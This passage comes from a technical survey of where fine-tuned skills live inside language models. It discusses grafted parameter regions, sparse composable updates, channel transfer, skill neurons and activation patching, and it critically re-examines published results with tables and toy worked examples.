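Transfer between MRPC and QQP is less symmetrical. Both tasks involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, but MRPC's region helped on QQP while QQP's region did not help on MRPC. The number of shared parameters is the same in either direction, so it can't explain the difference. MRPC's region may contain a general comparison of meaning, while QQP's may rely on patterns specific to questions. Grafting the shared parameters and the rest of MRPC's region separately would show which part helps on QQP.

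These results are better evidence that the regions are separate than that skills transfer. Every region's values came from training on all eight tasks, so SST-2's region may help with CR because CR's own examples shaped those values. Even with this shared training, most regions failed to help with most other tasks. Testing whether a skill transfers requires a model that was not trained on the second task, as when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted QNLI's region and tested it on SNLI.

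A model trained with AdamW on the eight tasks gave similar results, with little overlap between regions and transfer only to similar tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks at once encourages a model to separate its skills. This could explain why sparse grafts appeared here and not in their single-task AdamW models, but they didn't test it.

He and colleagues learned masks for GPT2-XL from the substitute datasets Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K, and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). This is a different kind of transfer because the masks copied values that fine-tuning had already set, so what transferred was at most the choice of which parameters to copy, rather than a skill.

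### Unions of regions

If each region mainly helps its own task, combining several regions should produce a model that can do just those tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues tried this with five groups of tasks from the eight-task model, grafting all the parameters in each group's regions. The grafts kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on the group's tasks and closely related ones, but did not do well on the others.

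Combining these regions is easier than merging separate models, because all the values come from one model. If two regions share a parameter, its value is the same in both, so no averaging is needed. The model's changes had also worked together during training. But each mask search tested its region without the others, so the regions were not guaranteed to work together without the rest of the update.

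Panigrahi and colleagues then adjusted each union with ten gradient steps on the combined loss of its tasks. This raised the recovered gain to around 80% and had little effect on the other tasks. The improvement after so few steps suggests that some of the gain had been lost because the regions combined poorly. Some could also have been lost because the individual regions may not fully recover their own tasks.

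The approach is appealing in practice because eight stored regions could replace 255 separate models, one for each possible combination of eight tasks. Whether a loss of 20–30% of the gain is acceptable depends on the use. It isn't clear how the loss grows with the number of regions, and Panigrahi and colleagues describe the approach as promising only for small numbers of tasks.

### Learning tasks one after another

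A model that learns tasks in sequence often gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Panigrahi and colleagues tried to prevent it by giving each task its own parameters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the new task and learn a region from it.
2. Return to the model being built up, and train only the parameters in that region that no earlier task has used.
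3. To run a task, graft only its own region and those of earlier tasks, resetting everything else to its pretrained value.

They trained on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. The last row below comes from their other experiment, in which they trained each region separately from the pretrained model:

| Accuracy (%) | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full fine-tuning | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
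| Ordinary training in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Regions trained in sequence | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| Each region trained separately | 87.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 |

Ordinary training lost about 20 points on QNLI, while the region method lost 1.5. But the model learned QNLI first, so the third step removes everything it learned afterwards. This rule makes forgetting impossible, and 86.5% is the accuracy from training QNLI's region. The rule also requires someone to identify each input's task so that the right model can be reassembled.

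Judging by the last row, storing three independently trained regions would work just as well if the task is known. Building on earlier regions brought no clear benefit but did little harm to the later tasks. A more demanding test would leave all three regions in place and measure QNLI on that single model. This would show whether later changes interfere with the QNLI skill even when the regions are kept separate.

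Each region has only about 5,000 parameters, so the method saves memory. It doesn't save training time, because every new task needs a full fine-tuning run to find its region before the restricted training begins.

### Reinforcement learning changes many of the same weights

Overlap is much higher between the sets of parameters that change during reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues compared these sets in pairs of runs. In the first two rows of the table, both runs used DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. In the last row, one run used DPO and the other PRIME, both starting from the same Eurus-2 model with 7 billion parameters. Chance levels are in brackets, and the Jaccard figures are calculated from the published overlaps:

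| What differed | Share changed, run 1 and run 2 | Run 1's changes also in run 2 | Run 2's changes also in run 1 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) | 43% (22%) |
| Training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) | 24% (12%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) | 27% (9%) |

Every overlap is well above chance. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that partly carries over between training settings.

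The overlaps are weak evidence about where particular skills are located. The runs shared 1.65 times as many parameters as expected by chance when only the seed differed, and 1.83 times as many when the data differed. If the changed parameters depended on what the model was learning, switching the data should have reduced the overlap more than switching the seed. These are single comparisons between sets of different sizes, so the increase may mean nothing, but they show no sign of the expected drop.

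The overlap is more likely to come from the common starting model than from a common skill. RL leaves almost all LayerNorm parameters unchanged, and *Sparsity Curse* reports the same for the token embeddings. When both runs leave the same parameters unchanged, their changes fall in the remaining parameters and overlap more by chance. This effect is small here because the input embeddings make up only about 7% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model like Tulu 3. Excluding them raises the chance level for the seed comparison from 36.7% to about 39%.

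Rounding could matter more, because small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily and both runs start with the same small weights. Overlap dropped to chance after Zhu and colleagues rotated some layers, which fits this explanation but also fits their view that the pretrained structure guides the changes. Comparing overlap only among weights of similar size would help distinguish the two explanations.

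Mukherjee and colleagues suggest finding a subnetwork with an algorithm that uses little compute, such as DPO, and reusing that subnetwork with a more compute-intensive algorithm. But the DPO subnetwork in the last row contains only a third of the parameters that PRIME changed. Training PRIME inside it might still work, since training even a random subset of parameters can be enough to learn many tasks, but success wouldn't show that the two algorithms need the same parameters.

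### Adding a language to a task

Regions can also be useful together without having much in common. Ansell and colleagues added their sparse language and task updates so that a model could do a task in languages with no labeled examples for it:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \phi_{\text{language}} + \phi_{\text{task}}$$

The language update comes from filling in blanks in ordinary text, mostly from Wikipedia. The task update comes from labeled English examples. Before training on these, Ansell and colleagues add the English language update, and afterwards they subtract it:

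$$\phi_{\text{task}} = \theta_{\text{after}} - (\theta_{\text{pre}} + \phi_{\text{English}})$$

This should leave the task update with less to learn about English. For example, adding the Quechua update to an inference update trained in English gives a model that judges whether one Quechua sentence follows from another. Covering every combination of 4 tasks and 35 languages would take 140 separately fine-tuned models, but only 39 sparse updates.

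"Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer" tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, named entity recognition and natural language inference. Many of the target languages, including Quechua, Guarani and Faroese, were absent from the models' pretraining data. The method outperformed adapters on all four tasks, which shows that weight changes learned from different data for different purposes can work together.

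Adding the English update before task training improved transfer by 2–3 points in preliminary experiments. Adding the target language's update seemed to help less when that language was widely used, which Ansell and colleagues call a paradox. Pretraining may have already taught the model most of what the update could add, but then the English update should not have helped much either.

Ansell and colleagues conclude that sparsity is essential because it makes collisions between updates less likely. Their language updates covered 4.3% of mBERT's parameters and 2.8% of XLM-R's, and two random regions of 4.3% would have a Jaccard overlap of only 2.2%. But fewer collisions may not be the main benefit. Wang and colleagues' image-model updates interfered badly even though no two of them changed the same weight. Sparse updates also leave more of the pretrained model intact and are less prone to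 overfitting. Comparing pairs of equal-sized updates, some forced to overlap and others kept separate, would show how much collisions matter.

### Moving abilities between models by channel

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* tests a coarser kind of region in larger models. Its method, ACT, selects channels to restore abilities that a specialist model has lost. A channel is one output of a weight matrix together with the row of weights that produces it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is better at mathematics than the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but scores much lower on science questions in languages other than English and Chinese.

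ACT runs the same examples through both models and averages the absolute difference in each channel's activation. It keeps the 1% of channels with the largest differences for each language, and combines the channels for nine languages. It then moves the specialist's weights in those channels 40% of the way towards the general model's values. This changed 4.73% of the parameters:

| Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics, 2 languages | Science, 9 languages |
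|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| Mathematics model with task arithmetic | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| Mathematics model with ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 |

ACT recovered 28% of the gap in science and lost little in mathematics. After a larger transfer covering 11.35% of the parameters, further training of all the parameters on 1,500 examples per language and subject raised the science score to 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for the same training without a transfer.

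The science scores cast doubt on whether an ability has moved. The questions come from GPQA, where each question has four answer options, so guessing would score 25%. The general model averages no better than this, and the mathematics model does far worse, probably because it often fails to give a valid answer. ACT may therefore have restored some of the model's ability to answer in the right form or language, with little effect on its knowledge of science. Counting invalid answers separately would settle this.

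The channel overlaps also suggest that language matters more than subject. The researchers describe the abilities as "naturally disentangled", but two random sets of 1% of the channels would share only 1% of their members:

| Abilities compared in the 7B models | Channels shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| English mathematics and English science | 67.6% | 51% |
| Arabic mathematics and Arabic science | 80.9% | 68% |
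| English mathematics and Arabic mathematics | 25.3% | 14% |
| English science and Arabic science | 26.5% | 15% |
| English mathematics and Arabic science | 21.0% | 12% |

Even the least similar pair shares 21 times as many channels as expected by chance. This may be partly because ACT doesn't adjust for a channel's usual activation size. A channel with very large activations can show a large difference on almost any input, so it would be selected for many abilities.

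The separation is even weaker in models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the channels for English mathematics, science and code overlap by 82–89%. The researchers suggest that many of these channels are in the output layer, which every task uses. When they merged three Llama 2 specialist models, they kept the top 90% of channels for each ability, so the merge provides no evidence for small, separate regions.

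They also found that an ability's channels stay largely the same across different fine-tuned models. For Qwen, they compared the general model with the mathematics specialist and then with a coding specialist. Both comparisons include the general model, so any unusual activations in it could produce the same channels twice. Using two pairs with no model in common would avoid this.

Choosing channels by activation identifies mostly different parts of a model than choosing those whose weights changed most. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics comparison, the two selections shared only 3.8–5.6% of their channels for mathematics and science in English and Arabic, though this is above the 1% expected by chance.

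## Skill neurons whose activations predict task labels

ACT chose its channels by comparing activations between two models, but activations can also be used to look for skills in a model whose weights never change. Wang, Wen and colleagues (a different team from the TALL-masks one) did this in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). They found single neurons in RoBERTa-base that predict the sentiment of a review about as accurately as the whole model does. They call these skill neurons and argue that pretraining creates them.

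### Steering a frozen model with a trained prompt

Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa with prompt tuning, which places extra vectors in front of the input, where the vectors for a text prompt's tokens would otherwise go. These extra vectors start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them until the model fills the blank with the right label word. The model's own weights stay frozen.

Each task has 127 trained vectors of 768 numbers each, a total of 97,536 numbers, which is about eleven times as many as a 0.01% graft copies.

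The network processes the extra vectors like ordinary tokens. Attention adds information from the review to them, so a neuron's activation at a prompt position depends on the review's content.

### Scoring one neuron

The method gives each feed-forward neuron a score called its predictivity:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one prompt position over the training examples. This is the baseline.
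2. For each validation example, predict "positive" if the activation is above the baseline and "negative" otherwise.
3. Compute the accuracy of these predictions. If it is below 50%, subtract it from 100%, because a neuron that is reliably low for positive reviews is just as informative.
4. Repeat this for every prompt position and keep the best result.
5. Repeat everything with five separately trained prompts and average the five results.

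As a formula, with $P_1$ to $P_5$ for the five prompts and $p$ for a position in one of them:

$$\text{Pred} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\; \max_{p \in P_i}\; \max\big(\text{Acc}_p,\; 1-\text{Acc}_p\big)$$

Suppose a neuron's baseline is 0.4 at one position and 1.0 at another, and there are six validation reviews:

| Review | Label | Activation, position 1 | Prediction | Activation, position 2 | Prediction |
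|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.9 | positive | 0.3 | negative |
| 2 | positive | 0.6 | positive | 0.7 | negative |
| 3 | positive | 0.2 | negative | 0.8 | negative |
| 4 | negative | 0.1 | negative | 1.5 | positive |
| 5 | negative | 0.3 | negative | 1.1 | positive |
| 6 | negative | 0.5 | positive | 0.9 | negative |

At position 1, the neuron predicts four of six labels correctly, or 67%. At position 2, it predicts only one correctly, but reversing its predictions makes five correct, so the neuron scores 83% with this prompt. If its best results with the other four prompts are 67%, 83%, 100% and 83%, its predictivity is 83%.

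Tasks with three labels need an extra step. Wang and colleagues split MNLI into two binary tasks (entailment or contradiction, and neutral or not), find the most predictive neuron for each, and train a small classifier on the two activations.

### One neuron against the whole model

They tested seven tasks. IMDB consists of film reviews, Tweet asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, and DBpedia sorts encyclopedia articles by topic. They reduced both topic tasks to two very different labels, business or sports for AG News and companies or athletes for DBpedia. The last column is for a pruned model described below:

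| Accuracy (%) | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neuron (two for Tweet and MNLI) | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

The skill neurons are comparable to the whole model on six tasks but 14 points worse on Tweet, although Wang and colleagues describe them as comparable on every task.

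One test of whether the model uses these neurons is to add random noise to their activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. On all seven tasks, this lowered accuracy much more than disturbing the same number of random neurons. When neurons were ranked by an older "selectivity index" instead, disturbing the top neurons did no more damage than disturbing random ones, as Morcos and colleagues had reported in 2018.

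The neurons also seem to be specific to a type of task. Rankings of neurons by predictivity were more similar between tasks of the same type, especially in the higher layers. On Tweet, adding noise to the neurons that best predict SST-2 or IMDB labels hurt performance more than adding noise to neurons for other types of task.

The pruned model keeps only the top 2% of neurons active in each of the top nine layers, about 61 per layer. Every other neuron in those layers is fixed at its baseline activation, so its constant output can be folded into a bias and its weights deleted. This removes a third of RoBERTa's parameters and makes it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Accuracy falls by about 7 points on MNLI and 1 to 5 points on most other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained new prompts for the pruned models and don't report results for keeping a random 2% of neurons, so some of the retained accuracy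 may come from the new prompts and the three unpruned layers.

Skill neurons also help predict whether a prompt trained for one task will work on another. An earlier indicator counted the neurons that two prompts both activate, and its rank correlation with actual transfer was 0.53. Counting only the top 20% of skill neurons raised the correlation to 0.71.

Wang and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the neurons merely react to certain words. Replacing the label words with random ones barely changed the rankings (an average correlation of 0.87), which is good evidence that the neurons don't depend on the particular answer words. Their other evidence is less convincing. They list words related to the top SST-2 neuron and conclude that these don't convey sentiment, but the words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which could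 all easily appear in a negative film review.

### Were the neurons there before tuning?

The main argument for an origin in pretraining is that the neurons can be found without training a prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random prompt vectors and with ordinary written prompts. As a control, they also searched a network with random weights:

| Accuracy of the best neurons (%) | Guessing | Random network, random prompt | RoBERTa, random prompt | RoBERTa, written prompt | RoBERTa, tuned prompt |
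|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

Pretrained RoBERTa has neurons that separate positive from negative reviews before any tuning, and it also has neurons that predict the labels in the two topic tasks. Chance can't explain the SST-2 result, even with a search over 37,000 neurons and 127 positions. With 13,470 validation reviews, chance would lift the best uninformative neuron only 2 or 3 points above 50%, which is about what the random network scores.

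The results on the other tasks don't support the claim that prompt tuning "only serves" to reveal existing neurons. On MNLI, the best neurons beat guessing by 7 points with a random prompt and by 41 points with a tuned one, so most of their predictive power appears only after training. On Tweet, RoBERTa does no better than the random network. The random network scored exactly 48.3% in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier always chose the most common label.

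The second argument is based on other training methods. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa with adapters and with BitFit, which leave the neurons' weight matrices frozen, and then disturbed the neurons they had earlier identified using prompt tuning. Accuracy again fell more than when they disturbed random neurons. Three quite different methods therefore rely on some of the same neurons, which is good evidence that pretraining made those neurons useful for the tasks. But BitFit does train each neuron's bias, which shifts how active the neuron is, so it does not leave the neurons completely unchanged.

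### What this leaves open for full fine-tuning

When the weights are frozen, a model can only learn a task by making new use of the neurons it has. Full fine-tuning can change any of the weights, so it could strengthen the existing skill neurons, turn other neurons into good predictors, or change the attention weights instead. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these, because the neuron weights were frozen in all of their models.

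The closest search in fully fine-tuned models used a different definition. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, rank neurons by an estimate of how much the loss would change if the neuron's output $\omega$ were set to zero:

$$R = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \omega}\,\omega\right|$$

They trained all the parameters of six models, three on classification and three on text generation. In each model, they compared the weights of the neurons most relevant to the training task with the weights of those most relevant to a new task. The more similar the weights were, the better the model did on the new task, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.97.

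Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is based on only six models, and models trained on writing tasks would probably do better on a new writing task anyway, which alone could produce a high correlation. Both sets of neurons also come from the same model, so any neuron in both sets has identical weights, and the similarity may mostly measure how much the sets overlap. Leng and Xiong didn't check whether the neurons were already relevant before fine-tuning.

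*Let's Focus on Neuron* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7b-chat, training only the neurons most sensitive to fine-tuning can outperform training the whole model, and that neurons important for one task tend to matter for others. This overlap fits poorly with the idea of neurons dedicated to one skill. The training result, like those from other kinds of sparse training, shows only where a skill can be learned.

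A more direct test would score every neuron in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after grafting a 0.01% region. If the same neurons ranked highest all three times, the graft would probably be working through neurons that pretraining had already made useful. Counting how many of the region's parameters belong to those neurons would also be easy.

### Misleading inputs

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to the encoder (the half that reads the input) of T5-base, a text model with 223 million parameters. In both models, they found a few highly predictive neurons for each dataset, mostly in the upper layers. Setting the top 1–15% of neurons to zero hurt performance much more than zeroing random ones. The basic finding replicates in a second type of model,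 though the effect was larger in RoBERTa than in T5.

They then used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model without changing their meaning, for instance with typos or synonyms. Prompts trained on ordinary data did badly on them:

| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
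| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

In T5, neurons that predicted labels on ordinary examples also tended to predict them on adversarial examples, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were close to zero. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that T5 may be more robust than RoBERTa because it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial examples.

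The evidence for this link is weak. It comes from two models, and the adversarial examples were built to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which would make T5 look more robust regardless of how its neurons behave. T5's 59.2% accuracy on adversarial QQP is no better than always giving the more common answer, which is right 59% of the time. Many of T5's neurons are almost never active, so they rank low on any dataset and raise the correlations, as Ackermann and Ohmer point out.

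They also found that almost all neurons predicted the adversarial labels better than the model did. Chance could explain much of this, because the score uses the best of 100 prompt positions. If the positions were independent, an uninformative neuron would score about 61% on a test set of 150 examples, which is higher than any of the adversarial accuracies in the table.

### Task neurons in larger models

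In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) looked for skill neurons in Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated how much the probability of each possible answer changes when a neuron becomes slightly more active, rather than using only activations. They then combined votes from a group of neurons to choose the answer. Across 22 tasks on Llama2-7B, most tasks needed at most 256 neurons for the best accuracy, though recalling facts usually needed more.

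The activations of many different small groups of neurons can predict a task's labels. Zhao and colleagues ranked all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B and tested groups of 64 from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Accuracy declined only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked group did better than guessing.

Neuron rankings in RoBERTa barely depended on the label words, but when Zhao and colleagues changed the answer words on a paraphrase task, neurons chosen with the old words became much less useful. The difference may be due to the scoring methods, since a score based on the probability of a particular answer word changes when the word does, while Wang and colleagues' score uses only activations.

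Leng and Xiong's experiments give numbers for what happens when task neurons are switched off in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on several tasks and set 10% of its neurons to zero:

| Average score | All neurons active | Random 10% off | Task's 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classification tasks | 87.7 | 84.8 | 76.0 |
| Six writing tasks | 45.6 | 42.3 | 32.0 |

Switching off the task's neurons reduces performance about four times as much as switching off random ones. But Leng and Xiong chose these neurons because they should have a large effect on the loss, so a larger drop is expected. The evidence for skill neurons would be stronger if the same neurons mattered much less for other tasks.

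In a second experiment, they trained only the task's neurons and raised the classification average from 53.3 to 83.2. Training the same number of random neurons raised it to 54.8. Xu and Zhang's random subsets did far better in the same model, probably because Xu and Zhang used a much higher learning rate.

A large drop in performance after switching neurons off can also mean that they are important for every task. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* describes an extremely small set of "keystone neurons" that stay highly active across many kinds of task and are mostly established during pretraining. Removing them makes the model collapse. Leng and Xiong's score multiplies a neuron's output by how sensitive the loss is to that output, so it could easily select such neurons for every task. *Sharing Matters* (2024) similarly reports that switching off neurons shared by all languages reduced accuracy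 more than switching off neurons specific to some languages.

### Predicting a label without causing the answer

The main objection to skill neurons is that a neuron can carry information that the model never uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied methods that rank neurons by how well a separate classifier can read a linguistic property from them, and found that the information encoded in neurons is not the same as the information the model uses.

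A network with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose it calls a review positive when $2h_1 + 0h_2 - 2h_3 + 1$ is above zero:

| Neuron | Activation, positive review | Activation, negative review | Predictivity | Model's accuracy with the neuron at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ predict the label perfectly, but the model ignores $h_2$. Meanwhile $h_3$ predicts nothing, yet the model fails without it.

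Neurons like $h_2$ are probably common. Once a model has computed its answer, many later neurons may reflect that answer without contributing to it, and each would predict the label about as accurately as the model does. In RoBERTa's last feed-forward block, for example, an activation at a prompt position can't affect the answer, however well it predicts the label, because the answer comes from the position of the blank and no attention follows that block.

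The neurons of larger models also carry information about the correct answer that the models don't use in their replies. On PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, Llama3.1-8B answered 50.0% correctly, no better than guessing. A vote based on its neurons' activations was right 86.0% of the time.

Perturbation partly addresses the objection. If noise in the top-ranked neurons hurts performance more than noise in random ones, the model must be using at least some of the top-ranked neurons. The test doesn't show which ones, since a group with a few neurons like $h_1$ and many like $h_2$ would give the same result. Random neurons are also a weak control, because predictive neurons may be more active or have more influence on every task.

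Wang and colleagues' comparison between tasks is a better control. Disturbing neurons that predict topics hurt sentiment classification less than disturbing neurons from other sentiment tasks, even though the topic neurons are also highly predictive of their own task's labels. General importance can't easily explain that difference. This comparison is the best evidence that skill neurons contribute to particular types of task, though it still concerns groups of neurons rather than individual ones.

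Testing neurons one at a time would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga's gradient estimate requires little computation, and it suggests that influence is spread widely. Most neurons affected the output, about half raising the probability of the correct answer and half lowering it. In Llama2-7B, the probability changed noticeably only when they adjusted more than about 1,000 neurons together. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, criticize earlier methods for identifying only neurons that support the right answer. Counting inverse predictors, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because a neuron whose activation is low for positive reviews can still help the model classify them correctly.

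In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the 2022 method to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. They correlated activations with any number that describes an example, such as the model's loss on it, but did not test causation. On multiple-choice arithmetic, they found a neuron whose activation was lowest on multiplication problems that can be solved from the last digit alone, such as 56,510 × 52,373, where the answer has to end in 0.

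This is a useful way to discover a shortcut in the data, and it needed no labels for the shortcut. But the neuron may just respond to problems where the shortcut works, without helping the model take it. The researchers describe their findings as correlational and leave causation to future work. Activation patching could test causation by replacing the neuron's activation on a shortcut problem with its activation from a problem without the shortcut, then checking whether the model's answer changes.

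## Weight masks compared with activation-based circuit discovery

A neuron's activation may predict a model's answer without helping to produce it. Activation patching tests for causation. Researchers save the activations from a run on one input, paste some of them into a run on another input, and check whether the answer changes. Circuit discovery repeats this test across the whole model to find the circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carry out a behaviour.

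A circuit, like a grafting region, is a small part of a model that seems responsible for a task. But a region contains weight changes made by fine-tuning, while a circuit contains the components that compute the answer, whether or not fine-tuning changed them.

### Patching a model with three components

Suppose a toy model reads "The apple is in box F, the book is in box Q. Box F contains the" and should continue with "apple". A second input, called the corrupted one, asks about box Q instead, so the right answer is "book". The model has three components:

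- The **finder** outputs +1 if the question is about the first box and −1 if it is about the second.
- The **fetcher** multiplies the finder's output by 2.
- The **recency head** always outputs −1, which favors the object mentioned last.

The model's score is the fetcher's output, plus half the finder's output, plus the recency head's output. A positive score means "apple" and a negative one "book". The original (clean) input scores 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the corrupted one scores −2 − 0.5 − 1 = −3.5. The table shows what happens when clean values replace corrupted ones:

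| Clean value pasted into the corrupted run | Score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | 0% |
| Finder | 1.5 | 100% |
| Fetcher | 0.5 | 80% |
| Recency head | −3.5 | 0% |
| Connection from finder to fetcher only | 0.5 | 80% |
| Connection from finder to score only | −2.5 | 20% |

The last column uses a formula that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies to letter counting:

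$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how strongly the model favors the clean input's answer. The formula has the same form as recovered gain, with the corrupted run in place of the pretrained model and the clean run in place of the fine-tuned one.

The last two rows are examples of path patching, which gives one receiving component the clean value and leaves the others with the corrupted value. They show that most of the effect goes from the finder through the fetcher to the score, so this chain is the main circuit.

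Patching the recency head restores nothing, although the head lowers every score by 1, because its output is the same for both inputs in this pair. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the performance measure can each change the conclusions drawn from patching in language models with up to 6 billion parameters. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruption methods push a model into abnormal states.

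*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls pasting clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising" and pasting corrupted activations into a clean run "noising". Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour breaks without it. These tests are much like those for sufficient and necessary regions.

### From single patches to a circuit

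Testing every connection takes one run of the model per connection, and even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 connections according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of the performance measure.

In the toy model, the finder's output differs by 2 between the inputs, and the score rises by 2 per unit through the fetcher. The estimated effect is 4, or 80% of the 5-point gap. This is exact because the toy model is linear. For real networks, a common variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over $m$ points between the two activations:

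$$\text{effect} \approx \Big|\,(\mathbf{e}_{\text{corr}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_k}\mathcal{L}\,\Big|$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations sent along the connection, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ is a point between them.

The slope for a grafting mask entry has a similar form to an edge attribution patching (EAP) score. Mask training recalculates the slope as the mask changes, but EAP scores each connection once, so it can misjudge components that matter only in combination.

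Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections, replace the activations everywhere else, and measure how much of the model's performance the circuit reproduces. This share, called faithfulness, is the circuit counterpart of recovery.

### Two different selections

| | Weight mask | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Individual parameters | Components and the connections between them |
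| What replaces the rest | Pretrained weights | Corrupted, average or zero activations |
| Which inputs it covers | A whole dataset | Usually input pairs built from a template |
| What it explains | The change made by fine-tuning | The computation that produces the answer |
| Models needed | Pretrained and fine-tuned | One |
| Cost | Fine-tuning, then a mask search | A few passes per input pair with EAP |
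| Readability | Thousands of scattered numbers | A diagram whose parts may have clear roles |

The two methods differ most in what replaces the parts of the model outside the selected set. A graft keeps the pretrained weights outside its region, but a circuit test disables the components outside the circuit, so the circuit has to include the components that process the words and compare them. If the pretrained model can already do a task, an empty region is sufficient for the graft, but the task still has a circuit.

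Circuits are also harder to find for ordinary text. Patching works best with pairs of inputs that match almost word for word but have different answers, and these are easy to write for the box task but difficult for film reviews. A mask search needs only labeled examples, but the regions it finds are hard to interpret because a list of positions in weight matrices doesn't show what the selected changes do.

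### Why patching between models can mislead

Researchers can study fine-tuning by running the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the same input and pasting activations from one into the other. However, this method can attribute the effects of fine-tuning to the wrong component.

Suppose the toy model's finder originally output only ±0.1, and fine-tuning strengthened it to ±1 without changing the fetcher. On the question about box F, the pretrained model scores 0.2 + 0.05 − 1 = −0.75 and wrongly answers "book". The table compares two ways of copying a component from the fine-tuned model:

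| Component | Score after pasting its activation | Score after copying its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fetcher | 1.05 | −0.75 |

Pasting the fetcher's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original model fixes the answer, even though fine-tuning never changed the fetcher's weights. The activation carries the improvement made earlier by the finder. Copying the fetcher's weights has no effect, as it should, because they are the same in both models.

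The problem is worse when researchers replace a token's whole vector, because the new vector carries the effects of every earlier fine-tuned layer and overwrites what the pretrained model had computed. A weight graft changes only how a component processes the vector it receives.

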